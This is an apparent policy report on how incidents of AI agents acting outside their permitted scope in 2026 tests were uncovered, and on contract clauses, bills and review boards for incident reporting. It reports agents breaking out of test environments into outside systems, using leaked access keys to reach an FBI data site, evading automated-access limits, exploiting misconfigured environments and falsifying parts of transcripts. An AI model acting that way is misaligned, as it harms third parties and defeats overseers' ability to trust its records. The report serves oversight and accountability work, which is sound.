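Researchers with no access to OpenAI exposed its use of outside websites by searching for text that its agents had left behind. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) describes six independent investigations that found matching usernames, identical strings of data and similar messages across sites. Some traced activity to internet addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Azure has many customers, so an Azure address is weak evidence on its own, but it adds some support when the usernames and messages also match.

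The Nightingale Collective's report on the German wiki showed people what the agents' messages looked like, so they could search for more. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI found 18 previously undisclosed sites. Nolan reports that others found nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa.

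Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, found that agents had collected access keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. Part of the evidence came from Vanderbilt University, where agents had requested a news page tens of thousands of times. A public page of visitor statistics had recorded their FBI queries, along with one person's access key. The researchers added that the agents had got around restrictions on automated access but had not hacked a private FBI database.

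This method is fast and requires no permission, and OpenAI could not redact the results. But it works only if public traces survive until someone looks for them. It can show that an agent posted a message, but not why it did so or who at the company knew. It would also miss a model's break-in to a private server if the only evidence was in that server's logs.

### Employees

Employees can reveal information that the public traces don't show. Some OpenAI employees told Reuters that the company had known about the wiki for weeks, and one told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while", according to Blumenthal's letter. But speaking to a reporter is risky because the main whistleblower laws protect reports to officials and managers.

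Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code bars Pentagon contractors from retaliating against employees who report certain wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement of a contract, violations of law related to a contract, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The law protects reports to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, an official who oversees the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. It does not list journalists or private evaluators. It is unclear whether the law treats a company as a contractor if its only agreement is an other transaction agreement (OTA).

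California's SB 53 adds protection for employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. An engineer who helps an agency use a model might not qualify for protection, and an ordinary break-in during a test might not be dangerous enough to be covered. SB 53 does not list private evaluators as recipients of protected reports either, so an employee who told METR more than the developer had agreed to share might have little protection under either law.

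Employees who do classified work have even fewer options. The Pentagon contractor law doesn't cover work for intelligence agencies. Those agencies' contractors have separate protection when they report to inspectors general, agency heads or the congressional intelligence committees. An employee who gives classified details to a reporter may be committing a crime, even if the details reveal a serious failure.

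### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Speed | Detail | Who can restrict it | Reach into classified work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records requests | Over a year from the 2025 Pentagon contracts to publication | Original documents with gaps | Agencies, companies and courts | Usually little beyond headings and dates |
| Congress | Deadlines of two to three weeks for letters | Depends on the answers, unless a committee issues a subpoena | Committee leaders and witnesses | Good in closed session |
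| GAO | Roughly half a year from chatbot test to release | Clear results, but no company names attached | GAO, and agencies for secret material | Possible, but the report may be secret |
| METR | 36 days from OpenAI's announcement to METR's report | Very high within the agreed scope | The developer | None in the published agreements |
| Outside researchers | Days, once they know what to search for | Good on actions, poor on causes | Nobody directly, but traces disappear | None |
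| Employees | Potentially immediate | Inside knowledge that is hard to verify | Employers and secrecy laws | Good, but only through approved recipients |

The most independent investigators tend to have the least access. METR saw over a thousand transcripts on OpenAI's terms, while the Nightingale Collective saw only public pages but could publish whatever it found. The wiki became public through the Collective, nine days after METR's report. METR could not reasonably have found it, because its investigation covered different agents and a much shorter period.

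If a model went outside its permitted scope during a classified test, the incident would probably leave no public trace, and a FOIA request would probably fail. An employee could report it to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, and either could investigate. The public would learn of it only if the government declassified the findings or a member of Congress mentioned them, as Warner did.

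## How a contract can require incident reporting

An agency that pays for a cyber test can specify in the contract who must be told about an incident and how soon. The standard federal clauses don't cover most test incidents, but the agency and the developer can agree to report more of them. This is easiest in an other transaction agreement (OTA), where they write their own terms.

### The parts of a reporting duty

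| Part | What it settles | Main options |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events count | Serious harm; any action outside the permitted scope; near misses as well |
| Clock | When the report is due | Counted from the event, from its discovery, or from the date of a required check |
| Recipient | Who gets the report | The customer, a regulator, an independent body, the victim |
| Content | What the report contains | A short notice, a full account, the underlying logs |
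| Protection | What the reporter need not fear | Penalties, use of the report in court, exposure of the reporter's name |
| Publication | What outsiders see | Nothing, statistics, a summary, the whole report |
| Sanction | What happens if nobody reports | Nothing, lost payment, a fine, exclusion from future work |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, on seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter is anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. A contract has to settle most of these, along with the deadlines for reporting and what a report must contain.

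An incident reporting system can aim to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them, and the goal affects most of the other design choices. Few systems do both, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to a body that can fine them. A government agency has the same problem with its suppliers, since it decides whether to pay them. One solution is for the contract to penalise a developer for hiding an incident but not for reporting one.

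Companies can avoid reporting incidents more easily when the rules are vague about what triggers a report. When American regulators were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems it had disputed. Exemptions can also backfire. Some states excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies relied on this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

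A cyber test allows a much more precise trigger for reporting, because the testers should already have a list of permitted systems. The contract can require a report of any contact with an unlisted system, so nobody has to estimate the damage or decide whether the model was misaligned.

There is a good case for requiring reports of near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm, so a system limited to serious harm would have missed nearly all of them. AI tests also produce near misses. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a review of recent internal evaluations found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of without compromising anything outside them. The drawback is the number of reports, but recording minor events in a simple list could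 keep this manageable.

For serious incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a quick first notice that the company can amend later. Anthropic changed its view of the cause between July and September, so the victims would have heard much later if the company had waited until it was sure.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) look for four qualities in a government body that receives reports: secure systems, technical skill, the power to act, and independence. An agency that helped set up a failed test is not independent, so someone else should also receive the report.

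The contract should also name a person for the developer to notify. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). By his account, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to report the breach, and its message might have gone unread in that inbox.

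Kolt and colleagues want developers to record who was involved in an incident, what caused it and how they responded. A report on a cyber test should also draw on network logs that the model cannot edit, because METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

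The Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up soon afterwards, lets pilots and other aviation workers report such events in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation, but it handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or pilots. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

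Wei and Heim write that the system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that other sources missed. A similar system for AI might have helped UK AISI, whose agents began acting outside their scope the day after Anthropic identified a break-in by the same model.

A similar system for American railways did much worse, even though NASA runs it too. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. A contract avoids this problem for tests that the government pays for by making participation a condition of the work. The aviation system may suit individual engineers better than companies. An engineer who sees an AI model act outside its permitted scope could report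 it to a body that neither buys nor regulates models.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and its possible successors

The United States briefly had an independent body to investigate major hacks. President Biden ordered it in 2021, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* explains. The NTSB investigates transport accidents but has no regulatory role, which makes companies more willing to work with it.

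A 2024 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board examined how Chinese hackers stole American officials' email from Microsoft's cloud. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It also found that the company had left an inaccurate explanation of the cause on its website for months, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it. The State Department had discovered the theft using detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for. The case is good evidence for using outside investigators and giving customers access to logs.

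The board could not compel companies to give evidence, so it relied on their voluntary cooperation. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), which strongly criticizes the decision, points out that the board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese intrusion into phone and broadband networks.

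Congress has at least two proposals for a successor. Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and investigate near misses, but it would not assign legal fault. A board created by law would be harder to abolish than one created by executive order, although a president could still leave its seats empty.

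Markey's board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. That scope might exclude many of the private companies that models broke into in 2026. A bipartisan bill from November would also create a cyber and AI review board and add safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

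Either board could explain a serious incident months later. A victim needs to know within days, and a contract can require that.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is a plain-language illustration, not text that any agency uses. It assumes that an agency is paying a developer to run a cyber test.

1. Before the test, the agency and the developer list the systems that the model may contact. The developer blocks all others and checks the block before every run.
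2. An incident occurs if the model contacts or acts on an unlisted system. A near miss occurs if a barrier or a person stops it from doing so, or if anyone finds an open route to an unlisted system.
3. The developer records the model's actions and all network traffic where the model cannot alter the records, and keeps them for two years. It checks each day's traffic for unlisted systems within three days.
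4. The developer reports an incident to a named official and to the agency's inspector general. It has 72 hours from discovering the incident or from the deadline for the check that should have revealed it, whichever comes first. It sends a list of near misses every week.
5. Within the same 72 hours, the developer warns the owner of any outside system that the model affected, with enough detail for the owner to investigate. If secrecy rules prevent this, the agency gives the warning.
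6. Every subcontractor accepts the same duties and reports to the agency as well as to the developer.
7. The developer delivers a full report within 30 days, classified if necessary. The agency publishes a summary within 90 days of the first notice, even if the investigation is unfinished. The summary gives the dates, the number of runs, the type of system affected, the harm and the repairs. It may omit names and unrepaired flaws.
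8. The agency does not reduce payment or future work because the developer reported on time. If the developer misses a deadline, the agency may stop the test and withhold payment.

Anthropic, at least, should accept the technical parts. It now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the environment, define the scope in the prompt and monitor runs live. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a way round it.

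Limits should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment that may be false. UK AISI's experience supports this advice. Its agents had internet access, but nobody had explicitly told them what not to do there, according to the legal news site Out-Law.

Anthropic's published conditions set no deadline for telling victims or the public, so the clause would add one. In the invented payroll test, however, the payroll company might be unable to enforce its right to a warning because it would not be a party to the contract. Sending the report to the inspector general partly addresses this, because somebody outside the test can then ask whether the warning went out.

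### Testing the clause against Anthropic's dates

The earliest incident in Anthropic's first review happened in April 2026. Anthropic identified it on July 24 and began notifying victims on July 27. The company has not published the exact day of the incident, so the table uses the first and last days of April to show when a victim would have learned of it under different rules.

| Rule | If the break-in was on April 1 | If the break-in was on April 30 |
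|---|---|---|
| What happened | July 27, after 117 days | July 27, after 88 days |
| 72 hours from discovery | July 27, after 117 days | July 27, after 88 days |
| Log check within 3 days, then 72 hours | April 7, after 6 days | May 6, after 6 days |

The break-in went undetected for 85 to 114 days, and notification took another three. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started on discovery would therefore have saved no time. The log check would have cut the total delay from between 88 and 117 days to 6, a reduction of more than 90%.

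This assumes that the check works. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, and its first full search missed a batch. Checking network traffic should be more reliable in this case, because the environments were supposed to have no internet connection, so any outside address would have been suspicious. This would be harder in a test like UK AISI's, where agents had legitimate reasons to go online.

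The fourth incident, a January break-in that Anthropic did not find until August, further strengthens the case for log checks. Under the clause, the victim would have heard by February 6. Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, would then have known that a supposedly sealed environment was open to the internet. If they had checked Irregular's other environments, they could probably have prevented the break-ins from April onwards.

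OpenAI's case shows the value of a reporting trigger that does not depend on harm. Its agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26. Under the clause, that alone would have required a report by June 1, 40 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running its own tests, so no government contract would have applied. But a report to someone outside the team might have prompted a more careful review of whether testing should continue.

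### Objections to a reporting clause

An agency might worry that reports would expose its secrets. Wei and Heim distinguish between security vulnerabilities, which can be risky to share, and safety hazards, which others need to know about to learn from them. The clause follows this distinction by keeping unrepaired flaws out of the public summary. Anthropic's July account gave dates, models and the number of runs without naming the victims, so a summary can be useful without identifying them. If the test's existence is secret, the agency could brief the congressional intelligence committees and publish only an annual count of incidents. The public would learn much less, but the victim could still get a warning that didn't name the agency.

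Companies also fear lawsuits. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in litigation. A contract can limit how the agency uses a report, but it cannot stop a victim from suing, and it should not, because the victim may have suffered a real loss. Congress could keep the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence. It already bars the NTSB's conclusions about an accident from civil damages cases. Some companies keep fewer records because of the risk of lawsuits, which is another reason to require logs.

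The most serious objection is that developers might refuse to take part in tests. Anthropic's response to the July incidents gives some reason to doubt this, because it paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models but later resumed them under stricter conditions. However, Anthropic chose those conditions itself, and a developer might resist terms that a customer imposed. The risk is greater for an unpaid tester such as UK AISI, which has no payment to withhold.

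Kolt and colleagues suggest an incentive that might help unpaid testers. Under their principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute safety information receive it from others. A developer about to test a powerful model would have a strong reason to find out how a competitor's model had escaped.

### Proposals in Congress and in procurement

Several bills from 2026 would create reporting duties outside contracts. None appears to have become law by early December:

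- A House Republican's bill from June would make developers of advanced AI report serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).
- The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, from July, would also require incident reports, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the text).
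- Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would have NIST collect voluntary, confidential reports and give all reports about the same event a single identifier.

Warner's bill defines a safety incident much more broadly than the state laws do, as any event that "materially increases the risk" of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. Many break-ins during tests could qualify, even without a death or a billion-dollar loss. But the bill would not require anyone to report them. It would, however, require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for violations.

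Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether new rules are needed. In December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new regulation, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

A procurement rule could come sooner. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) note that White House memos from 2024 required government contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to federal agencies. The White House replaced those memos in April 2025, but they are a precedent for such a rule. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth could presumably also order a reporting clause for all the Pentagon's AI contracts, as he did with the "any lawful use" provision.
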